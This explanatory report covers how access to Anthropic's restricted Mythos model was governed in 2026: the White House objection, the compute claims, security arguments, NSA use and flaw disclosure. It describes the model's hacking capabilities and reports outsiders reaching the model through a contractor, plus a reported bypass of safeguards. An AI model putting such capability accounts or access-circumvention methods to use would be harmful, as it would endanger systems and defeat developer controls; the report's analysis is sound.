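# Government influence over access to restricted AI models, and the argument from limited computing power

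## What is a restricted frontier model, and who decides who may use one?

A restricted frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time and that its developer offers only to organisations it has picked in advance. Most commercial models are available to anyone who opens an account and pays. In 2026 the leading American developers stopped offering some of their strongest models this way, because those models had become good at breaking into computer systems. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave to about 50 organisations. Anthropic chose those organisations itself, but before the end of the month the White House had opposed its plan to add about 70 more, partly on the ground that the company lacked the computing power to serve them all without slowing the government's own use, according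 to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

### How a developer controls access

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable computers can run the model.

Developers of closed models keep the weights private, on machines that they own or rent. The customer's software sends a request with credentials that identify the account, and the developer's machines run the model and send back the answer. Large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer some closed models to their customers, by agreement with the developer. In either case the customer never receives the weights, so the developer can decide which accounts get access, how much they may use and when they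 must stop.

Anthropic sets detailed rules for access to its most sensitive services. The current version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, in effect since 6 October 2026, sorts security professionals into three tiers, with fewer blocks on risky requests at each higher tier. Individuals must show a government photo ID, and organisations must supply a business registration number. The second tier allows an organisation up to 75 users and the top tier up to 25. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" when it sees activity that breaks its policies.

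A developer can also let people benefit from a restricted model without letting them prompt it. In August 2026 Anthropic began to run its code-scanning product on a restricted model. The customer submits code and receives a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but cannot ask the model for an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that most of the danger comes from users who can steer the model directly. "Access" to a restricted model can therefore mean quite different things, so a count of organisations with access is of little use without knowing which kind they have.

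All of this depends on the developer keeping the weights private. Some companies instead publish them, creating an open-weight model that anyone may download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes release as a spectrum, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models with public weights, data and code. A developer cannot undo the release of weights. Hosting sites can delete the file, which stops casual users, but they cannot remove copies that people have already made. A company that serves a closed model can correct a fault for every user at once, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install the correction. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards.

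Theft and competition also limit what restriction can achieve. A stolen copy of the weights would be outside every control described above, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of expert views on safety research. Restricting a model therefore mostly delays wider access to similar capabilities.

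### Compute, inference and tokens

Training and running AI models both take compute, which is the capacity of chips together with the electricity and time they need. Training builds the model and is a very large but finite job. Inference, the work the finished model does to answer each request, continues for as long as people use the model and takes more compute the more they use it. A developer with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between training and inference, and then divide the inference share among its customers.

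Developers measure that use in tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The model reads its input as a string of tokens and writes its answer one token at a time. Developers generally charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, because writing takes more work per token.

Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. If a security team has the model read two million tokens of code and write 200,000 tokens of analysis, the reading costs $50 and the writing $25, for a total of $75. Real investigations can cost far more, because a model that works on its own for hours keeps rereading its material and writing notes to itself.

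For what follows, the computing time a model uses matters more than its price. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the page that launched the programme for Mythos users, Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free usage. At list prices, that would buy four trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. Anthropic would need enough chips to process them, whatever it charged.

### What Claude Mythos Preview can do

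Anthropic built Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model, and its skill at hacking came from its skill at programming and at carrying out long tasks without help. Descriptions of it often mention zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about, and exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to make a system do something it should not.

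In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic's staff used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three that the maintainers had already repaired:

- In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, the model found a flaw 27 years old that let an attacker crash any machine running the system simply by connecting to it.
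- In FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without noticing the problem.
- In the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it linked several flaws together so that someone with an ordinary user account could take complete control of the machine.

The model found and combined the Linux flaws without human guidance, which worried Anthropic more than its finding bugs. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the ability to turn flaws into complete attacks as one of the company's main reasons for limiting the release.

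Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the model, reports that Mythos Preview scored 0.83 on CyberGym with one attempt at each task. CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw in real software from a general description. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.67. An older test made of hacking-competition puzzles was no longer useful, because the new model solved all 35 puzzles on all ten tries.

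In another test, researchers gave each model 50 groups of crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn any of them into an exploit that could run an attacker's code. Opus 4.6 exploited one underlying bug, unreliably, while Mythos Preview exploited four. The researchers had removed some of the browser's normal defences, including the sandbox that confines a web page's code, so a successful exploit in this test was not a complete attack on a Firefox user.

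In outside tests, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network, which no earlier frontier model had finished. The testers estimated that the attack would take a human expert more than ten hours, but the network had weak security and nobody actively defending it. The model failed on a second simulation, of the kind of computer system that runs industrial equipment, and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The testers treated these results as a minimum measure of the model's ability, because performance was still rising when it reached its token limit.

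These figures describe the April 2026 model, and stronger models have followed. By November, Anthropic was offering vetted organisations Mythos 5.2 at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the original price. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 76.3% on one cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for the previous version.

### Why Anthropic withheld it, and whom it let in

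One reason to restrict Mythos Preview was that general release would have given attackers and defenders the same tool at the same time. Finding a flaw is the first step both in repairing it and in exploiting it, and attackers can often move faster than the people who must write, test and install a repair. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities before long, and it wanted the organisations that maintain important software to have a head start. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block dangerous requests while allowing legitimate ones, and it planned to test new ones on a less capable model first.

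As far as Anthropic's own account goes, no outside or internal rule dictated the decision. A footnote in the system card states that the choice did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits it to particular precautions as its models grow more capable. The company used its own discretion and could later revise the decision. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that in June the company put Fable 5, a version with built-in blocks, on general sale.

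*Asymmetry by Design*, a paper from June 2025, had already proposed favouring defenders, an approach it calls "differential access". It advises developers to release low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones, and limit the most dangerous to a few selected defenders. In the most restrictive case it allows for, only a model's developer and governments may use the model. The paper also warns against excessive caution. Attackers may get similar tools from open-weight models, by theft or by building their own, and defenders denied access would then have to face them without such tools. The harm from restricting a release therefore grows as rival models catch up.

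Anthropic called its version Project Glasswing. The launch announcement named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, for a total of roughly 50. The terms limited participants to cybersecurity work, which could include scanning their own systems and open-source software. Anthropic monitored their use for abuse but did not automatically block suspicious requests, because it had vetted the users and expected them to make requests that would be alarming from anyone else.

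The announcement described the sort of organisation Anthropic wanted but set no numerical test for admission. Anthropic gave a clearer criterion on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the company's own estimates that a successful attack on any of the new members' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

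OpenAI announced a comparable programme, Daybreak, on 11 May 2026, with partners including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. By August, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it had one tier for general defensive work and another for specialised hacking models, and OpenAI approved applicants after checking their identities and limited how they could use the models.

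### The government bodies involved

Until spring 2026, developers decided who could use their restricted models. Anthropic had talked to US officials about Mythos Preview before the launch, and its announcement offered to help governments assess the risks, but it gave them no part in selecting partners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations that wanted the model spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It also pointed out that selective access lets the companies earn money from models they consider too risky to sell openly.

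Four parts of the US government have since become important to the question of access:

- **The White House**, meaning the president and the president's staff, sets policy across the government and can direct federal agencies through executive orders.
- **The National Security Agency (NSA)** gathers intelligence from communications and other signals and protects national security computer systems. It was also an early user of Mythos.
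- **The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)** helps civilian federal agencies and the operators of services such as power and water defend their systems.
- **The Commerce Department** promotes and regulates trade, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may go to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

Anthropic's descriptions of how it picks users changed over the following months. It said the June expansion resulted from several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others. Since October, it has reviewed every application for the top tier of its verification programme jointly with the government, so it gives applicants no target date for a decision.

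## What happened when the White House opposed wider access to Mythos in April 2026?

By late April 2026 Anthropic had proposed giving about 70 more companies and organisations access to Mythos Preview, which would have raised the total from about 50 to about 120. Trump administration officials told the company they opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 29 April in an article by Robert McMillan and Amrith Ramkumar, which also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Most of what is publicly known about the objection comes from that article and a shorter Bloomberg report later that evening, both of which rely on anonymous sources.

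### The government as a user of Mythos

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) described the administration as seeking wider access to Mythos for itself. It reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met White House officials on 17 April, and that the White House called the talks "productive and constructive". Two days later, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was already using the model. By the end of the month several agencies had access, and the White House was working to add more.

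Relations between the company and the administration were still poor. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models, which was now in court. In the week before the Journal's story, the administration abruptly dropped its plan to put an Anthropic researcher in charge of the government's AI evaluation office. Yet on the day the story appeared, Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) described officials looking for a way to restore the relationship, because agencies across the government were eager to use Mythos.

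The officials who objected to new users worked for a government that was also a user, and its needs were growing. They therefore had a practical interest in how much of Anthropic's capacity other organisations used, in addition to any concern about hacking.

### The security objection and the compute worry

The Journal reported two reasons for the opposition. Several people familiar with the matter told its reporters that "administration officials" had told Anthropic they opposed the expansion because of security concerns. Only one of those people said that "some White House officials" also worried that Anthropic would not have enough computing power to serve so many more organisations without hampering the government's own use of the model.

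Officials told Anthropic that they opposed wider access for security reasons. Some officials were worried about computing power, but the Journal did not report whether anyone raised this with the company. The article does not give names or offices for the officials who held either view, so readers cannot tell whether the same people held both.

Bloomberg's *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) then reported that an unnamed administration official had confirmed to its reporters that members of the administration had told Anthropic they disagreed with the plan for roughly 70 more users. This is good evidence that the objection existed, but it adds nothing on compute, because the article cites the Journal for that part of the story. The only evidence for the compute worry is therefore a single anonymous account of what unnamed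 colleagues were thinking.

The White House's own comment was much vaguer. An official, again unnamed, told the Journal that the administration was balancing innovation and security while working with companies on the safe release of AI models. This statement fits either reason and doesn't commit the government to one.

The same article also reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, and other advisers had speculated that Anthropic kept the original release small partly because it had less computing power than its competitors. This theory about the company's motives on 7 April cast some doubt on its safety explanation, but it did not concern the effect of 70 more users on the government's service.

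Later coverage blurred these distinctions. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* put compute in the headline and presented Sacks's view of Anthropic's capacity as part of the government's reasoning. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* summarized the Journal's story as opposition "due to a lack of compute" and did not mention security. Readers who relied on such summaries would have mistaken the weaker of the two reported reasons for the main one.

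### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg on the night of 29 April. Soon afterwards, a spokesperson said in a statement to Axios, "Compute is not a constraint", and added that the company was in friendly talks with the government about letting in more organisations. The spokesperson also mentioned shared priorities and thanked the administration for its partnership.

Anthropic's statement is the only on-the-record part of the exchange over compute. It flatly contradicts the worry but gives no figures. It does not address security, and the company neither confirmed nor denied that officials had opposed its plan. The mention of talks about more organisations shows that Anthropic still meant to expand access.

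Both sides had reasons for their positions. Anthropic was about a month away from filing for a stock market listing, so it had reason not to want investors or customers to think it was short of computing power. Officials who depended on the model had reason to fear that wider access would slow it down. The Journal's article supported the officials' concern by reporting that Anthropic had recently signed deals for more computing power with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but that this capacity would take time to come online. It supported Anthropic's position by reporting that AI companies can give priority to chosen users, such as the government.

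### A request without a legal order

No report of the episode mentions a legal order behind the objection. The Journal first wrote that officials "oppose" the expansion, and about a week later that they had "asked Anthropic to hold off". The later article, by Amrith Ramkumar, Brian Schwartz and Natalie Andrews, was reposted by Sarkari Forms as *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. Some commentators went further. The blogger thezvi wrote in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that the White House had "ordered" Anthropic not to expand, but doubted that it had any legal standing to do so.

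Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* that, as of the start of May, the White House had no specific authority to block a model's deployment, had no defined threshold for doing so, and was not acting under any law. Anthropic could in theory have gone ahead, but on Hashim's reading it held back to avoid damaging its already troubled relationship with the government. The Journal also reported in its first article that the White House had rebuffed a "request" from Anthropic, which suggests that the company had sought the government's agreement before adding anyone.

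Hashim argued that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy capabilities that matter to national security, but he complained that officials were improvising. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes most government intervention in business, thought the refusal did little harm but set a bad precedent. In his view, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour people with connections. These critics disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but they agree that a company cannot predict or contest a decision that has no written basis.

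The government did use a legal instrument later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to shut off its newest models for every customer. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

### Five weeks of talks

After the objection became public, Anthropic did not go ahead with the 70. Officials in the administration, meanwhile, disagreed about how to respond to Mythos. Vice President JD Vance had told the heads of the largest AI companies on a call in April that the new models could lead to attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments were not equipped to handle. The White House then put the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, in charge of its response to Mythos. According to the Journal's second article, Cairncross's moves to control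 access frustrated other officials who wanted more say, and some in the administration and in Congress thought the whole response was an overreaction. Sacks said on a podcast that people were treating the model as "some existential threat", which he did not believe it was.

"The White House opposed it" therefore describes the position of only part of a divided administration. Bloomberg Law's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reported that on 6 May the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote on X that the president and his administration were "not in the business of picking winners and losers" in AI and cyber security. Her colleagues had just expressed a firm opinion on who should have Mythos, and her post did not settle that question.

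The first sign of movement came from Japan. On 12 May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been one of the officials on Vance's call, met representatives of the country's three largest banks in Tokyo. Accounts of the meeting differ in how much Bessent promised:

- The US side signalled that it would "positively consider" granting the banks access, according to *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*, a news report published on 13 May under that title.
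- The Nikkei newspaper thought it likely that Bessent had informed the banks of access they were about to receive, as Reuters' *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026) relayed.
- A person with direct knowledge expected the banks to have the model in about two weeks, according to Yamaguchi, Uranaka and Nussey (2026), in *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks*.

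All three are consistent with a change of attitude within two weeks of the objection. The first is the strongest evidence of the government's power over access. Anthropic controlled the accounts, and no law gave the Treasury a role in assigning them, yet the banks took their case to the Treasury secretary, and the Japanese government also pressed Washington to give them access.

### The expansion of 2 June

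On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Five weeks earlier, officials had opposed a plan to add 70.

Anthropic credited "several weeks of close collaboration" with its existing partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software and the US government. In that statement, it did not say that officials had approved the list. The company gave no names, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). However, a spokesperson said that the new group included government organisations, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026).

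Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* nevertheless named Samsung, the American software company Okta, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, and Euroclear and Swift, which handle securities settlement and payment messages for banks around the world, among the new members. People familiar with the matter also named NATO and the European Union's cyber security agency. The new members came from countries including Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Until shortly before, the only known user outside the United States had been the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

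On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models before release. The order did not give the White House the legal basis it had lacked for its April objection. In Hyperdimensional's *leviathan waking*, Ball quotes a clause stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models.

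Anthropic did not mention the April objection in its announcement, and no official publicly explained what became of it. The officials may have withdrawn it, Anthropic may have changed the plan to meet it, or the faction that favoured wider access may have won the argument inside the White House. The talk of collaboration and Bessent's part in the Japanese case make it more likely that Anthropic negotiated with the White House than that it openly defied it, but they do not show what either side gave up.

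It is also unknown whether the 70 organisations from April were among the 150, because the Journal did not name the 70. Reuters had reported in April that Anthropic hoped to add European and British banks, and thezvi believed that European firms were the ones the White House was keeping out. Some overlap is plausible because the June group included European financial institutions, but Anthropic could have dropped any of the original candidates and still reached 150.

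It is also unclear what happened to the worry about compute. The larger expansion might mean that Anthropic had found more capacity, that it had promised the government priority, or that the worry had never mattered much. The number of organisations is a poor guide to compute use, since one large bank scanning all its code could use more than dozens of smaller members.

It is unclear whether the government attached its own conditions on top of Anthropic's security requirements, and accounts of a dispute soon afterwards conflict. According to the White House, officials threatened Anthropic with export controls around the beginning of June, after learning that an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports a different account from a source close to Anthropic, who said that the organisation was a global telecom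 company, that Anthropic had always worked closely with the government on expanding access, and that it withdrew the telecom company's access without being threatened. If the White House's account is right, either officials had not checked every organisation by name, or they had missed something that they later considered serious enough to threaten export controls.

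## Why do national security agencies object to wider access?

The officials who opposed Anthropic's plan in April told the company they objected on security grounds. The Journal and Bloomberg explained the separate worry about computing power, but did not identify the threat behind the security objection. Several arguments could support that objection. More users mean more accounts that someone can steal or misuse. Mythos finds flaws faster than people can repair them. A foreign intelligence service might get to use the model, or learn enough from it to build a copy. Agencies that break into foreign networks may also want a better tool than their adversaries have.

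### More users, more ways in

Every organisation that Anthropic admits adds employees, contractors and computers that an attacker can target. Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 full-time staff at Microsoft, according to internal slides that ProPublica reviewed. If every member had that many, about 2,500 people would have access across the original 50 organisations, and about 6,000 across the 120 that Anthropic proposed in April.

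The risk of an outsider gaining access grows with the number of organisations that have access. If each organisation has the same small chance, p, of letting an outsider in over a year, and these lapses are independent, the chance of at least one lapse among n organisations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, an illustrative figure, the chance is about 40% for 50 organisations and 70% for 120.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to Mythos on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and had used it regularly since. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes.

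The group's method was simple. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, one member was a contractor for Anthropic. Using that member's access, the group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's past practices, which had been exposed in an earlier data theft from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

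When the White House objection became public a week later, Lowenkron and Anderson cited this episode as an example of the risk. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, had already told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the member companies, and that each addition to the "elite group" made a leak more likely. He also said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence, and if he was right, keeping more defenders out would have done little good, because the most important adversary would already have had the tool.

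The episode is strong evidence that restricted access can leak, but weaker evidence against adding 70 organisations. The group got in through one of Anthropic's vendors, and Anthropic would have had vendors however few partners it admitted. Its failure to notice is more troubling. The group had been using the model for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story, and according to Bloomberg it still had access. If Anthropic could not spot a few curious hobbyists among 50 organisations, it would have even more trouble finding a careful spy among 120.

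A stolen account does less lasting damage than stolen weights because Anthropic can close the account. Anthropic can also make members improve their security before they get access, as it did in June. That lowers p, the chance that any one organisation is compromised, and the total risk is sensitive to p. At 0.4%, 120 organisations carry about the same total risk as 50 do at 1%.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can repair them

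On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades on the industry's scale. Several partners told the company they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. These results are the main argument against keeping the group small, since each new member can search software that nobody else is searching.

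The same update contains the best evidence for the other side. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which have public code and often rely on volunteers to maintain it. It published the number of flaws at each stage, from suspected to repaired.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
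| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

The 530 include 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked at maintainers' request. The gap between 530 and 75 is partly due to timing, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public and most of the reports were recent. Anthropic also thought it had missed some repairs that maintainers did not announce. But it acknowledged that some maintainers had asked it to report more slowly because they could not keep up. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average.

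Large companies struggled too. ProPublica viewed a recording of a mid-May meeting at which Microsoft managers urged engineers to clear a growing backlog. In April alone, Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. The managers treated 31 May as the date by which the rest of the world would catch up. One engineer asked whether adversaries would have Microsoft's bugs on 2 June if the model came out on 1 June, and colleagues said yes. Microsoft released fixes for more than 200 flaws in June and more than 600 on a single day in July.

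A backlog of unrepaired flaws is dangerous because an attacker who breaks into a company's bug tracker gets the flaws the model found without needing access to the model.

A flaw remains dangerous after a patch is released, because the patch shows attackers what was wrong and many users take weeks to install it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Anthropic had tested how fast Mythos Preview could exploit that delay. The researchers gave the model patches for the Firefox browser and the core of Windows released after its training data ended, so it could not have read about the flaws beforehand. It produced its first working demonstration against Windows in 31 minutes. It crashed the system with 18 of the 21 Windows flaws and built eight complete exploits, the slowest in 5.7 hours, for roughly $2,000 each. From 18 Firefox patches, it built eight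 exploits that could run an attacker's code.

Real attackers are also moving quickly. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises Google's data on the first eight months of 2026, when monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers use 141 flaws in that period, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and its researchers attribute most of the growth to flaws that were already public. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in software for controlling computers remotely. One group of attackers was using it within four days of the announcement, and five more groups within a week. Still, attackers used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, so twice as many disclosures does not mean twice as many attacks.

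The patching bottleneck supports the officials if new members would mostly send reports to people who are already overwhelmed, but it supports expansion if they would repair their own code. Anthropic's update gives some evidence on this. In three weeks, business customers repaired more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on a weaker public model. Anthropic explained that these customers were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also found and fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos Preview. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that attackers can never use those flaws again.

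Keeping a company out also does not remove the flaws in its software, and it leaves the company less time to fix them before attackers have similar tools. The backlog is therefore a good reason to choose members that can fix what they find and to pay for more repair work, but a poor reason for a general halt. The government has since taken on part of the repair work through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks AI-found flaws and coordinates their repair, as Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes.

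### What a foreign service could gain

A foreign intelligence service could get access to Mythos by recruiting an employee of a member organisation, stealing a password or working through a member with ties to its government, as the White House alleged in the case of the telecom company. Any Glasswing account would be valuable to such a service because it came without automatic blocks on suspicious requests.

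The service would gain a tool for finding flaws in American systems. If it collected enough of the model's answers, it could use them to train its own model, a technique called distillation. The White House has accused China of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, according to *The AI arms race everyone’s ignoring* (2026), a security company's commentary published by Federal News Network. The service could also run Mythos on its own government's software to learn which weaknesses American agencies were likely to find, and then fix them.

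According to the same commentary, Google found that groups linked to China and North Korea are seeking to use AI to find security flaws. In May, Google reported that hackers had used an AI model to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw that let them bypass two-factor authentication.

Denying a foreign service access to Mythos only matters if it cannot get something nearly as good elsewhere. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, cites Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Those hackers evidently had a model that was good enough, which is the main weakness of the agencies' argument.

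On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Much of this had already happened by late August. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had by then introduced a growing number of models with similar capabilities, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). Anthropic began selling Fable 5 a week after the prediction, though the government soon pointed to a reported way to bypass its safeguards.

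The evidence is less clear for models that anyone can download. Axios reported in early June that some of them were already finding bugs about as well as Mythos. According to RUSI's analysis, open-weight models were catching up with closed models on cyber tests, but closed models kept an advantage in the hardest part, working out how to exploit a flaw. A foreign intelligence service with skilled staff can do some of that reasoning itself.

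The argument was therefore strongest in April, when no rival model had matched Mythos in public tests, and it weakened over the summer. It regains some force whenever a developer builds a stronger restricted model, but officials then have to weigh a lead of perhaps several months against the repairs that excluded organisations could have made in that time.

### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA has a larger stake in these questions than any other agency because it both defends and attacks networks. Its director is the National Manager for national security systems, the government networks that carry classified or military information. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out this role in detail. The agency also breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence, and its director leads US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. In written answers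 to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), the officer nominated for these posts promised to keep "a strategic balance between the distinct roles".

The NSA has used Mythos in its defensive work. In a controlled exercise, the model found flaws within hours in nearly all the classified systems it examined, according to testimony by Senator Mark Warner reported in TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. Officials later clarified that the model had not exploited the flaws. The agency has also used it to look for flaws in Microsoft's software, and the model's speed impressed the testers, according to Curry (2026) in *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*.

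There is less evidence of offensive use, and nobody has confirmed that the NSA has used Mythos in an attack. In August Defense One relayed a New York Times report that the agency was evaluating the model's ability to identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarised an earlier *Financial Times* report, based on anonymous sources, that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. Tom's Hardware, covering the same report, wrote that the sources expected the model to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran.

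On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". He did not say which models the NSA already had, or whether any developer had given it one before release. "Access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy inside a government network or testing a model for security. By then Executive Order 14409 had made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models count as covered frontier models. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had already said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access, as Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported.

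The NSA could seek access for itself without trying to keep others out. The case for doing both is that a lead over adversaries is valuable. If American agencies can use a tool that an adversary lacks to find weaknesses in its networks, they can gather intelligence they could not otherwise get, and the adversary cannot easily find and fix the same weaknesses. Each additional user makes it more likely that the tool or its findings will spread. Kosiba has described competition with China over AI in stark terms, and on that view even a few months' lead is worth protecting.

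Routine software repairs can also reduce the lead. Governments and companies around the world run much of the same software, so when a vendor repairs a flaw, it protects both American hospitals and foreign ministries. An agency that was using the flaw to read a ministry's messages then loses access. The cryptographer Matthew Green has argued that the supply of usable exploits could shrink if companies use AI to find and repair flaws continuously (reported in Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*). The NSA can therefore gain from an unpatched flaw, even while its defensive staff would want it fixed.

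### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

The US government has a procedure for settling this conflict called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. The government created the process in 2010 and kept its existence secret until 2014, when a severe flaw called Heartbleed came to light in widely used encryption software. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known of the flaw and exploited it. The intelligence agencies denied this and cited the process as evidence that they would have disclosed the flaw.

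The journalist Kim Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, gives the steps under the original charter:

1. An agency that finds an unknown flaw sends a description to the secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
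3. If the agencies cannot agree, the members of a review board vote.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to carry it out. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders every year, or at once if it learns that criminals or foreign states are using the flaw.

The NSA serves as the secretariat, according to the National Law Review. The board includes agencies with defensive duties, such as the Department of Homeland Security, alongside the CIA and Cyber Command. Its members weigh defensive needs, intelligence and police work, commercial effects and relations with other countries.

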